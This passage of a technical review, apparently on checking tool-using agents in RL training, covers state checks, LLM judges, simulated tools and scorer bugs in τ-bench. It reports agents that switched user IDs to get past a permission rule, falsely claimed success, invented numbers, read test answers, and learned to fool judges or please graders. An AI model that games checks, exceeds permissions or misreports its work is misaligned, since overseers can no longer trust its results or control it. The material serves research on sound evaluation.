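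Such conditions should describe what the policy requires or forbids. Requiring the whole sequence of calls to match a reference run would bring back the false rejects that state checks were meant to avoid. Comparing calls with an expected list worked reasonably well as a check on Cao and colleagues' judge, but an unexpected call isn't always wrong. For example, GPT-5's offer of a new booking would have led to an unexpected call that the policy allowed.

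Consent is hard to establish from the messages alone. A program that only looked for the word "yes" before each change would miss the problem with the customer who agreed to pay $69, because that customer had said yes. To catch it, the program would need to extract the price from the agent's message and compare it with the charge. Extracting the price is easy if the agent has to use a fixed confirmation form, but much less reliable if it can phrase the offer freely.

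A program can compare "5 pm" in a message with a departure time of 23:00 once it knows which flight the message refers to, but it can't easily decide whether an agent has misrepresented an insurance rule or left out an exception the customer needed to know about.

### Rejecting forbidden changes as they happen

Checking permissions when the agent makes a call prevents forbidden changes, which logs and later inspection cannot do. It also catches changes that the agent would have reversed before the end.

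However, the hotel environment did reject the two calls that broke its permission rule. The agent then got past the rule by changing the user ID. The rule can only work if a login system sets the acting account and the tool has no argument for changing it. All three attempts would then have failed in the same way, and the agent would have had to report the problem or ask for approval. A recovery task would need to make one of these possible, for example by including a supervisor who can grant permission.

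Zeng and colleagues also use rejections during RL, penalising the agent for each call that a trigger blocks. After every call, they also compare the database with the target and penalise steps that increase the distance between them. This can expose a harmful change that the agent later repairs, but it can also penalise the agent for removing the amenity at the user's request, because the target still contains it.

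The table shows which violations each remedy can catch. A "yes" assumes that the developer has written the relevant rule and that the agent can't alter the records the rule depends on.

| Violation | Extra records in the database | Code that reads the trajectory | Rejection at execution | Reading of language needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges an amount or payment method the user didn't accept | Yes, with a stored quote | If the agreement has a fixed format | Yes, with a stored quote | If the agreement exists only in conversation |
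| Acts under someone else's account | Yes, with a log | Yes, if the correct account is known | Yes, if the login system sets the account | No |
| Makes a forbidden change, then reverses it | Yes, with a log | Yes | Yes | No |
| Skips a requested removal and restoration | Yes, with a log | Yes | No | No |
| Opens records it has no right to see | Yes, with a log of reads | Yes | Yes, with permissions on reads | Only if the right depends on the conversation |
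| Claims to have made a change that it didn't make | No | Can confirm that the call is missing | No | Yes, to recognise the claim |
| Gives a wrong price or departure time | No | Sometimes, by comparing values | No | Usually |
| Invents or misstates a policy rule | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Puts a false claim in a handover note | If the system fills in the facts | For fixed fields | For fixed fields | For free text |

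In the successful airline runs that were flagged, more than half of the violations were false statements about policy or data. Better logs and permissions would not address most of these. A program can catch some wrong prices and times, but a person or a language model has to read what the agent wrote to find an invented refund rule.

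## When to add an LLM judge, and when to do without an executable environment

Agent World Model uses an LLM judge to decide whether the whole attempt succeeded, even though every task comes with code that inspects the database.

### Why Agent World Model lets a judge decide

In one music-streaming task, the agent must find the song "Blinding Lights" and save it to a playlist called "Driving Vibes". A language model has written a Python function for this task that compares the database before and after the attempt, lists the tracks added to the playlist and reports whether the song is among them. GPT-5 then reads the function's output, the trajectory and a plain-language description of success and failure, and chooses one of four labels. A completed task gets a reward of 1, a partly completed one gets 0.1, and an agent error or environment error gets 0.

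Wang and colleagues argue that checking success with code alone works only if the developer can specify success perfectly and observe it reliably in the database. In a generated environment, a tool may time out or save only part of a change. They add that the developers of established benchmarks, including τ²-bench, had to correct scoring rules that produced wrong results.

Under its instructions, the judge should label a task as completed only if the database confirms success, but it should not rely fully on the code's results because they may be empty or wrong. The judge can therefore pass an attempt that failed the code check.

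Wang and colleagues print three cases. In one, the agent looks up an item's bid history, and both the code and the judge mark the attempt as successful. In another, a tool error leads the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. A judge that read only the trajectory might pass this attempt, because the later calls all succeed. A state check would have caught the failure without a judge, because the original event is unchanged in the database.

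The judge does better than the code in only one case, where the agent tries to create a fitness-style "routine" and the database is the same before and after. A check that expects a change fails the attempt, whereas the judge passes it because it treats the request as having already taken effect, based on the trajectory. Wang and colleagues describe this both as a harmless repeat and as an infrastructure error. If it was a repeat, the routine already existed and the task was faulty. A target state from a reference run would also have shown no change, so a check against that state would have passed the attempt. If the tool failed to save the routine, the user doesn't have one and the judge's verdict is a false accept.

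### Code, judge or both

Wang and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with each kind of reward. The judge-only version reads the trajectory without the database evidence. The code-only version checks the database changes and the agent's final answer. The table shows percentage scores on BFCLv3 (a function-calling benchmark), τ²-bench (first attempts only), and MCP-Universe (which uses real tool servers).

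| Model size | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Both | 64.50 | 22.57 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Both | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 8.38 |
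| 14B | Both | 70.18 | 39.03 | 12.29 |

Combining code with the judge gives the best score in every comparison except for one tie. The judge alone beats code alone in six of the nine comparisons, although Wang and colleagues describe code alone as an improvement on the judge alone. At 14B, using either one alone lowers the model's τ²-bench score from the 36.69 it had before training.

This is good evidence for giving a judge access to the database. It is weaker evidence that a state check needs a judge, partly because the rewards differ in another way. The code-only reward is 0 or 1, while the combined reward also has the 0.1 for partial completion. That sounds minor, but GRPO computes the advantage of attempt $k$, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, as

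$$A^{(k)}=\frac{R^{(k)}-\bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose one of 16 attempts is partly complete and the other 15 earn 0. Its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and it would be exactly the same if the reward were 1, because dividing by $\sigma_R$ removes the scale. With the code-only reward, all 16 attempts earn 0 and the model learns nothing about the outcome. Roughly a quarter of the training tasks were never solved by any attempt, so this could account for much of the gap.

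The code also had no target state from a reference run to compare with. A fairer test for LOGIGEN or StateForge would keep their exact comparison, give both versions the same partial credit, and add a judge to only one.

The judge costs about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or about $173 for the longest run, which had 96 steps. To test its reliability, Wang and colleagues had three models judge 100 trajectories five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times on 90.8% of the trajectories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.0% and an open Qwen model on 76.3%. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that repeated the same mistakes all five times would still score 100%.

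### How judges compare with known outcomes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared LLM judges' verdicts on correctness with the database verdicts of τ²-bench. The hard cases are false successes, in which the agent tells the customer that a refund or booking has gone through but the benchmark records a failure. These made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail.

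Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result across five judges and five prompt styles was 0.64. Adding the benchmark's task specification gave 0.63 at best. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

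The judges also tended to rate agents that falsely claimed success above agents that admitted failure. Both should get zero reward, so training with such a judge would teach an agent to claim success when it has failed.

The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. Some of the false successes could also be good attempts that the benchmark wrongly failed. Advani manually checked how the agents' closing messages were classified, which wouldn't reveal such benchmark errors.

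*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids the second problem by building a small support desk with a scripted agent that is always right, then inserting one fault at a time. This gave 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 33% of the clean runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged no clean runs and caught all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check.

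The judge did badly on the replies themselves, catching only 18% of cases where the reply contained an invented promise to the customer. A set of eight coded rules caught none because the rules didn't read the reply. The judge's low score weakens the case for leaving language to it, although Cao and colleagues confirmed most of GPT-5's flags in their audit. The choice of model matters a great deal, and an 8-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's test flagged every clean run.

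High agreement with people can also hide many false accepts. *ParaAgent* (2026), which uses a judge to reward tool use, reports 81% to 89% agreement with human labels on 100 trajectories, depending on the quality judged. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time on good and bad attempts alike, and a share $p$ of attempts succeed. The share of accepted attempts that are actually failures is

$$\frac{0.1(1-p)}{0.1(1-p)+0.9p}.$$

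Of the attempts such a judge rewards, 10% would be wrong when half of all attempts succeed, but 68% would be wrong on tasks so hard that only one in twenty attempts succeeds.

### What happens when the judge supplies the reward

Zeng and colleagues didn't test their concern that agents would learn to please a judge. A judge that tends to accept bad attempts gives an agent more to exploit than one that tends to reject good ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on smartphone tasks and examines the cases that nearly all of them got wrong. Judges built on one language model mostly rejected good attempts, while those built on another mostly accepted bad ones. These errors alone don't show that an agent will learn to exploit them.

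Judges have been exploited in other settings. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, planted empty answers and similar tricks in a maths model's fine-tuning data. The model learned to use one of them to fool its judge in 12 of 21 later RL runs on hard problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimizer that raised its scores by filling explanations with keywords that a judge scored highly. The developers had tuned a judge to 80% agreement with human labels on 15 directories, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

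Neither case involved a customer-service database, so the size of the effect in LOGIGEN's setting is still unknown.

### Simulating the tools

Some developers don't build an executable environment. They have a language model make up the tools' responses instead, so there is no database to check and they need an LLM judge.

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from the names of twelve domains, such as finance and travel. Its system, SimSAT, generates specifications for 1,062 tools in 65 imaginary applications, then writes tasks for them. If a user asks to remove everything over $20 from a shopping cart, the simulator invents the cart only when the agent first asks to see it. It then has to keep track of the contents when the agent deletes an item and looks again.

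Ordinary code checks the arguments of each call and the format of each response. A language model checks whether each response is consistent with the earlier ones. Finally, another model judges each completed trajectory three times and keeps it if at least two verdicts are positive.

Lee and colleagues trained models with SFT on 13,506 trajectories and tested them on AppWorld and OfficeBench, two benchmarks with working applications that the models hadn't seen. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 25.2% to 74.5% on AppWorld's normal test set, and from 46.4% to 60.0% on OfficeBench tasks that span three applications. When the training data came from a simulator that couldn't see earlier calls, the same model reached only 58.7% and 50.4%, so tracking state helped even though the state was simulated.

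The data still contains errors. Human annotators disputed 8 of 100 trajectories that the judge had accepted. A language model separately checked 26,716 responses from 1,000 trajectories and judged 96.0% valid, leaving about one invalid response per trajectory on average. For lookups that depended on an earlier change, it judged only 88.7% valid.

Those errors evidently didn't prevent large gains from imitation, but they might do more harm in RL, because the agent can learn to seek out whatever the simulator gets wrong. Wang and colleagues trained agents by RL with GPT-5 simulating the tools, using the same tasks and tools as in their executable environments. These agents scored lower on τ²-bench than those trained in the executable environments at all three model sizes, for example 31.39% against 39.03% at 14B, and every simulated tool call required a call to GPT-5.

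### Inferring the database from the conversation

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* keeps the idea of a target state but has a language model infer the final state. Each scenario specifies the user's goal, the facts the user and the system start with, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. If the user wants to add $100 to a balance, the expected balance is $100 higher. As the agent works, a state tracker reads the whole interaction so far and records what the database would now contain. A judge compares the last inferred state with the expected one.

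The paper, from PayPal, reports human agreement above 90%. Two experts and the judge labelled 50 conversations. All three agreed on whether the agent had completed the goal in 82.7% of cases, and on each of two labels for invented information in 94.7%. The average across the three labels is 90.7%, but goal completion is the label used to select training data. Some of the disagreement may be between the two experts, so the judge's own error rate could be lower than 17%.

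In a setup where GPT-5 ran the simulation, replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the scores of five agents by 5 to 12 percentage points but did not change their order. This makes the method more useful for ranking agents than for deciding whether one is good enough to deploy.

SFT on successful trajectories from GPT-5 raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 65.64% to 77.34% on held-out scenarios. Training it on its own successful trajectories raised it only to 67.11%. The larger gain remained with a different judge, so it isn't just a result of one model's bias, but the tests used the same kind of simulation as the training.

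The main argument for the method is that executable environments are expensive to build. The paper cites AppWorld, which took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months. That argument is weaker now that Agent World Model can generate an environment for about 57 cents. The remaining advantage is that a company can describe a tool it hasn't finished building and start collecting conversations that use it. A generated shop won't necessarily behave like the company's own payment system.

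### Rubrics based on required actions

SynthAgent, described in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), narrows the judge's job. A language model first plans a workflow, such as checking the logs, confirming the state of a database and rolling back a faulty release. It then withholds some details so that the agent has to ask the user for them. A strong model attempts each task several times, and another model extracts the required steps and questions from those attempts for a rubric, which also lists forbidden actions.

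If $N$ is the share of required steps completed, $Q$ the share of required questions asked, and $F$ is 0 after any forbidden action and 1 otherwise, the reward is

$$R=F\cdot\frac{N+Q}{2}.$$

A judge still decides what counts as a completed step, but it checks a specific list that includes lookups and questions a final database state wouldn't show.

The simulated tools may return results that don't match what the agent has done. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so Lyu and colleagues want the same call to return the same result each time. They keep a shared list of earlier calls and responses for each task, and the simulator reuses a response when it finds an equivalent call. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent that reads a record, changes it and reads it again may therefore get the old value. If one agent cancels an order and looks it up, an agent in another attempt that hasn't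 cancelled the order could also be told that it is cancelled. A real database avoids both problems because its response depends on the current state of that attempt.

Even so, RL with SynthAgent raised Qwen3-8B from 15.0% to 34.5% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, from 32.5% to 57.2% in retail and from 8.8% to 38.2% in telecom. Some of the gain came from 4,000 maths and search problems in the training mix. Training on those problems alone gave 22.0%, 38.2% and 26.1%. The synthetic tool tasks added almost nothing when the requests contained all the details, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning to ask for missing details. Open models generated the 15,096 tasks, using about 25,000 tokens per task.

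Simulation is a reasonable choice for SFT across many kinds of tools, especially if the developer then tests the model in a working environment. It also suits tasks that are mostly conversation. For RL on tasks that move money or change bookings, an executable environment is worth building, because over thousands of attempts the agent can learn to exploit errors in a simulator or judge.

### Dividing the work between code and a judge

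With an executable environment, the judge only needs to assess what code can't check. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-support system at Uber that divides the work roughly this way. Code compares the final records with correct answers, counts records to catch unwanted additions, and checks factual claims in the agent's reply against the tool results. A judge assesses qualities such as coherence. They report that when rewards depended only on the outcome, about 40% of rewarded attempts misrepresented a constraint, but they don't explain how they measured this, and they give no training results.

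How the scores are combined matters as much as who gives them. Suppose the reward is half state check and half judge. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails the state check, the judge's half is the only thing that differs, and training reinforces the most convincing failure. Multiplying avoids this:

$$R=S\cdot T\cdot J,$$

where $S$ is the state check, $T$ is a set of coded checks on the trajectory and $J$ is the judge's verdict, each 0 or 1. The judge can then turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. Any partial credit should come from code as well, for example from the share of target changes that the agent made.

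A workable order is:

1. Look for environment faults. If a call timed out, repeat the attempt in a fresh copy. If a tool crashed, replay the reference run, and drop the task if that crashes too. Agent World Model gives environment errors a reward of 0, which counts against the agent whenever other attempts in the group succeed. But dropping every crashed attempt would let an agent escape a failure by causing a crash.
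2. Compare the final state with the target. An attempt that fails gets no credit from the judge, however good the conversation looks.
3. Run the coded checks on the trajectory, such as which account the agent used and whether the amount it charged matches the accepted quote. These should only subtract. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives each step either 0 or −1 for suspicious patterns, such as rerunning the same test command to look persistent, so an agent can't earn anything by satisfying the checks.
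4. Send the remaining attempts to the judge with narrow questions. "Did the agent state a refund rule that isn't in the policy?" is better than "Did the agent do well?" The judge should have the policy and the tool results, and should quote the sentence it objects to, so that a program can confirm that the agent wrote it.

This order also saves money. If 30% of attempts reach the judge, Agent World Model's $1.80 per step falls to about 54 cents.

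Asking the same model to judge an attempt several times helps less than independent votes would, because the votes share the model's blind spots. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a system that cuts false accepts by requiring a unanimous vote. If errors were independent, requiring three unanimous votes would reduce a 10% false-accept rate to 0.1%. But Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority of three. The survey also describes judges that query the live environment for evidence, which is more promising because it gives them new information.

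The state check will sometimes be wrong, so the judge should be able to report a suspected fault in it without changing the reward. The report has to identify the row or field that differs from the target and give a reason that a program or a person can test, for instance that the agent chose a different hotel that also meets the request. The failure stands unless the test confirms the fault, in which case the developer corrects the target or the comparison rule and rescores every attempt at that task.

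For the routine that never appeared in the database, the judge's output would have to include the claim that the routine existed before the attempt began. One query to the initial database would show whether it did.

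## Testing the checker and the simulated user

A state check is a program, so it can have bugs. These bugs are easy to miss because most developers treat the check's result as the definition of success and have nothing to compare it with.

### A scoring function that changed the database

Junjie Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* examines a bug of this kind in the original τ-bench. To compute the target, the scoring function resets the database and replays the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's database. If someone scores the same attempt again, the function compares the reference solution with itself, so the database check passes even if the agent only said goodbye.

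The bug doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the function records a hash of the agent's database before the reset, and τ-bench uses that first result. Chen's software scored each attempt again after the conversation had ended and stored the second result. Users of τ-bench had already reported the bug, and Chen measured its effect on the scores.

The data came from 4,320 attempts at 30 retail tasks, with four agents and six models playing the customer. Chen couldn't reproduce the conversations, so he replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the recorded ones exactly. After the correction, 1,244 attempts changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, so the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

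| Agent | Recorded success (%) | Corrected success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6 | 52.5 |

The bug also distorted the comparison between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, though its lead was too small to be meaningful, and after the correction it was clearly behind two of the Qwen models.

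Checker errors don't always change how agents rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. A stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for training, because the model learns from the verdict on each attempt.

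The τ-bench function also adds the reference solution's calls to its record of what the agent did. Chen cites a user's audit of a public archive, which found that 1,523 of 2,334 airline records ended with these extra calls. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the whole solution. A developer who used such records for SFT would unknowingly train a model on the reference solution.

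τ²-bench avoids the problem by replaying the agent's calls and the reference calls in separate, fresh environments. But replaying can introduce other errors. A tool that returns the current time gives a different result on the second run, and a tool that saves a change and then reports an error can leave it unclear which state the agent should get credit for.

### Planting bugs on purpose

Chen also wrote eight checks for scoring functions. Five of them test for side effects:

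- Scoring must not change the database.
- Scoring an attempt twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which a program scores the attempts must not affect the verdicts.
- If scoring crashes halfway, the function must restore the database and report the error.
- When a conversation ends, the database must still contain what the agent left there.

The other three use attempts that are already known to be right or wrong. An agent that changes nothing must fail, even if it recites the facts the user needs. The reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer must both pass.

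Chen tested the checks by planting 21 bugs in the scoring function for τ-bench's retail and airline domains and for a small artificial domain. Of the 63 combinations of bug and domain, 57 measurably changed the function's behaviour, and the checks caught 54 of those. They raised no false alarms on the repaired function. A more basic set of checks caught 34 and ran in a little over half the time. The full set caught more because it also checked scoring order, crashes and alternative spellings.

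The three misses were the same bug in each domain, a function that hides errors that occur during scoring. The crash check causes an error and then tests how the function responds. If no error appears, the check records the test as "not applicable". A simple precaution is to treat "not applicable" as a failure until someone has explained it.

The checks also missed a real bug in τ-bench. Its scoring function looks for the required text anywhere in the agent's reply, so if the answer is 54, a reply of 540 passes. Chen compared this function with a corrected one, and the eight checks gave identical results for both because none of them included a nearly right answer.

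Chen wrote both the bugs and the checks, so the result of 54 out of 57 doesn't indicate how many unknown bugs the checks would find. The checks also couldn't be applied to AppWorld, because outside software can't reconstruct the correct end state from its logs. Developers who generate their own tasks already have the reference run, so they don't have this problem.

### Wrong answers in the tasks

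A bug-free scoring function still gives the wrong verdict if the target is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. In one retail task, the reference solution exchanges an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In an airline task, the reference solution sends a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

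Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks lacked necessary detail. In one task, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. They estimate that errors limited the best possible score to about 70% in airline and 92% in retail, and they report that the problems carried over into the same two domains of τ²-bench.

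Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, changed the scores considerably:

| Model | Airline, original (%) | Airline, corrected (%) | Retail, original (%) | Retail, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. Part of the increase in scores is due to clearer requests, which make the tasks easier, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wrong targets.

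#### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. The tasks that the empty agent passed call for a refusal, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The paper also found that an agent could pass another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by printing the whole database, because the output would include the required text.

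An agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing because the reference solutions were wrong. In at least three of the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the reference solution was empty although the customer should have received a cancellation, a change of date or a new ticket. An agent that correctly made the change therefore failed.

However, correcting a target can also let an agent pass without doing the task. In the corrected certificate task, the agent only has to look up the customer and the booking, which leaves the database unchanged. The new target is correct, but an agent that ignores the customer now passes too.

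Others have since removed or repaired tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set, and Princeton uses only the other 26 for its main results. Some rewards still conflict with the recorded actions after the fixes in τ³-bench, which Barres dates to March 2026. Chen cites an audit of 300 τ³-bench retail records that found this conflict in 24 of them.

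People could correct the τ-bench tasks by reading each one, but LOGIGEN generates far too many tasks for that.

### Six tests to run before training

Zhu and colleagues' *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* has three requirements for checks that compare states. The target must cover every state that a successful attempt could reach. The comparison must include data that should stay the same. The target must also be complex enough that an agent can't reach it through trivial changes. Developers can use the following tests to check these requirements.

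| Test | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the reference run in a fresh environment | Pass | A faulty reset, random data, or a comparison that includes timestamps or generated IDs | A reference run that does the wrong thing |
| Submit no action | Fail, unless the agent should refuse | A task that is already complete, an empty reference, or a scorer that reads the reference database | Tasks that need only one trivial change |
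| Submit a valid alternative | Pass | A target that is too narrow, or a vague request | Alternatives nobody thought of |
| Replay the reference run, then alter one unrelated record | Fail | Tables or columns that the comparison ignores | Harm that leaves no trace in the final state |
| Score a failed attempt twice | Fail both times, with the database unchanged | A scorer that alters the data | Errors that are the same every time |
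| Have people review a sample | Agreement with the checker | Wrong targets and misread policies | Rare errors |

The tests for replay, inaction, unrelated changes and repeated scoring don't need a language model, so a program can run them on every task and rerun them whenever the environment's code changes.

To catch more errors, a developer should also run the no-action test with an agent that recites the required facts without changing anything, and with one that prints the whole database. An agent that changes nothing should pass the state check on tasks where refusing is correct, but the developer should count these tasks. If they make up 38% of the training set, a model that can complete only 30% of all tasks would get more reward by refusing everything.

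Valid alternative solutions, which the checker should accept, are the test cases that take the most work to write. Booking two flights in the opposite order is a good first case because it tests how the checker handles generated IDs. Cuadron and colleagues' corrections suggest others, such as an airline task in which a customer's new booking could correctly include zero, three, six or nine bags, but the original check accepted only zero. Failed attempts by strong models can also reveal valid alternatives. If several models' results differ from the target in the same way, the target may be wrong.

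For the unrelated change, the program can edit the database directly, one column at a time. In the travel portal, it might change the purpose of another employee's trip, then the departure step of the new booking. Either change should make the attempt fail. If the second doesn't, the comparison leaves out a column that matters.

Scoring twice works only if the program also compares the database before and after. In Chen's experiment, a version that compared only the two verdicts caught none of the 57 planted bugs.

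Human reviewers should see the request, the policy and the rows that changed, but not the checker's verdict. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents, combines this kind of review with planted errors. People agreed with 122 of 128 verdicts, and the other six were split evenly between false accepts and false rejects. The checker caught 174 of 180 errors planted in the finished documents. It was weakest on damage to a document's internal structure, catching 33 of 36 cases. At least one of the misses was a harmless change to how a spreadsheet was displayed.

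The number of reviews needed depends on how small an error rate the developer wants to rule out. If reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen accepted attempts and find no false accepts, the 95% upper limit on the false-accept rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 attempts, the rate could still be 3%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300.

### Why reinforcement learning finds small faults

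A false-accept rate of 1% is often harmless when a developer filters trajectories once for SFT. But in RL, the model learns from the accepted attempts and then produces new ones, so a behaviour that exploits a fault can spread.

Suppose a model completes a task properly in 40% of honest attempts, and one attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that always fools the checker. After one round of filtering, the trick makes up about 0.25% of the accepted attempts. Now suppose that the model learns to reproduce the accepted mix exactly, makes new attempts, and goes through the filter again. If $x_k$ is the share of attempts that use the trick after $k$ rounds, and $p$ is the success rate of honest attempts, then

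$$\frac{x_k}{1-x_k}=\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{k}\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}.$$

With $p=0.4$, the trick accounts for 60% of attempts after eight rounds. It spreads more slowly in real RL, because the model changes more gradually and $p$ should rise as the model improves. If honest attempts always succeeded, the trick would have no advantage. Faults are therefore most dangerous on tasks the model can't yet do properly.

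RL also gives a model many chances to find a fault. LOGIGEN trains for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64 and eight attempts per task, or 512,000 attempts if the batch size counts tasks. A trick that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would appear about 50 times even if training never reinforced it.

An exact state check is harder to trick than a judge because the agent has to reproduce a target that it can't see. But the agent can still pass by doing nothing when the target equals the initial state, or by listing every possible answer when the checker searches for a piece of text. It might also be able to read the target. If a training program reused τ-bench's database after scoring without resetting it, the next agent could look up the finished booking. Zhu and colleagues explain that KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics chips, had a similar leak because it left the correct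 results in memory, where the submitted code could read them.

### Evidence that agents exploit checkers

Agents sometimes find such shortcuts without any training on the task. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, an agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed this test suspiciously often. The agents could contact the server themselves, and success fell by 10% after the developers blocked this.

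*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes shortcuts two agents took on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce research results by running code. After several errors, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 put made-up numbers in the program. Another, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found the answers in a public dataset and acknowledged that the dataset was for testing AI agents.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tests whether RL teaches this. Each of its four environments contains a loophole, such as a way to tamper with the reward or a flawed self-evaluation. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. This is good evidence that models trained with RL can find a fault within their reach. But the loopholes were planted to be found, so the results don't show how often a model would discover an accidental bug in a customer-service database.

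### Models that aim for the grader's approval

Beyond particular tricks, a model might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the user or developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a genuinely helpful one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so a high score on a correct state check can't distinguish them.

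To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They put the information in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might recognise a prompt as a test.

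Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

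They also tested harmless preferences in coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader rose during RL. Its response to conflicts that didn't involve a grader changed much less.

The comparison between the two copies is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the model's behavior, since only the documents differed. The evidence that RL increased this tendency is weaker because it comes from one training run, the trend varied between evaluations, and none of the checkpoints had the safety training that a released model normally gets. The tasks also involved coding and honesty, so the results don't show that training on database checks has the same effect.

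Learning to exploit one faulty checker may make a model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick specific to one environment earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment. In the model, reward-seeking can prevail over other behaviors even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is diverse enough.

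This would be a problem for systems like LOGIGEN, which generate thousands of environments so that models learn general skills. But a prediction from a simplified model is much weaker evidence than an experiment, and diverse environments also reward general competence.

### When the agent learns the simulated user

An agent can overfit to the language model that plays the customer, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. They set the simulator's temperature to 0.1 in one run, for predictable replies, and to 1.0 in the other, for more varied ones.

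The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The retail score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, although its training reward did not fall. The same agent's score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer.

The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward during training but remained stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1. It eventually overtook the other one.

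A perfect state check doesn't prevent this because it only decides whether each conversation ended in the right state. Training maximises the average of those verdicts over conversations with one particular simulator. If $U$ is the simulator, $u$ a sequence of random choices it makes, and $\pi$ the agent, training tries to increase

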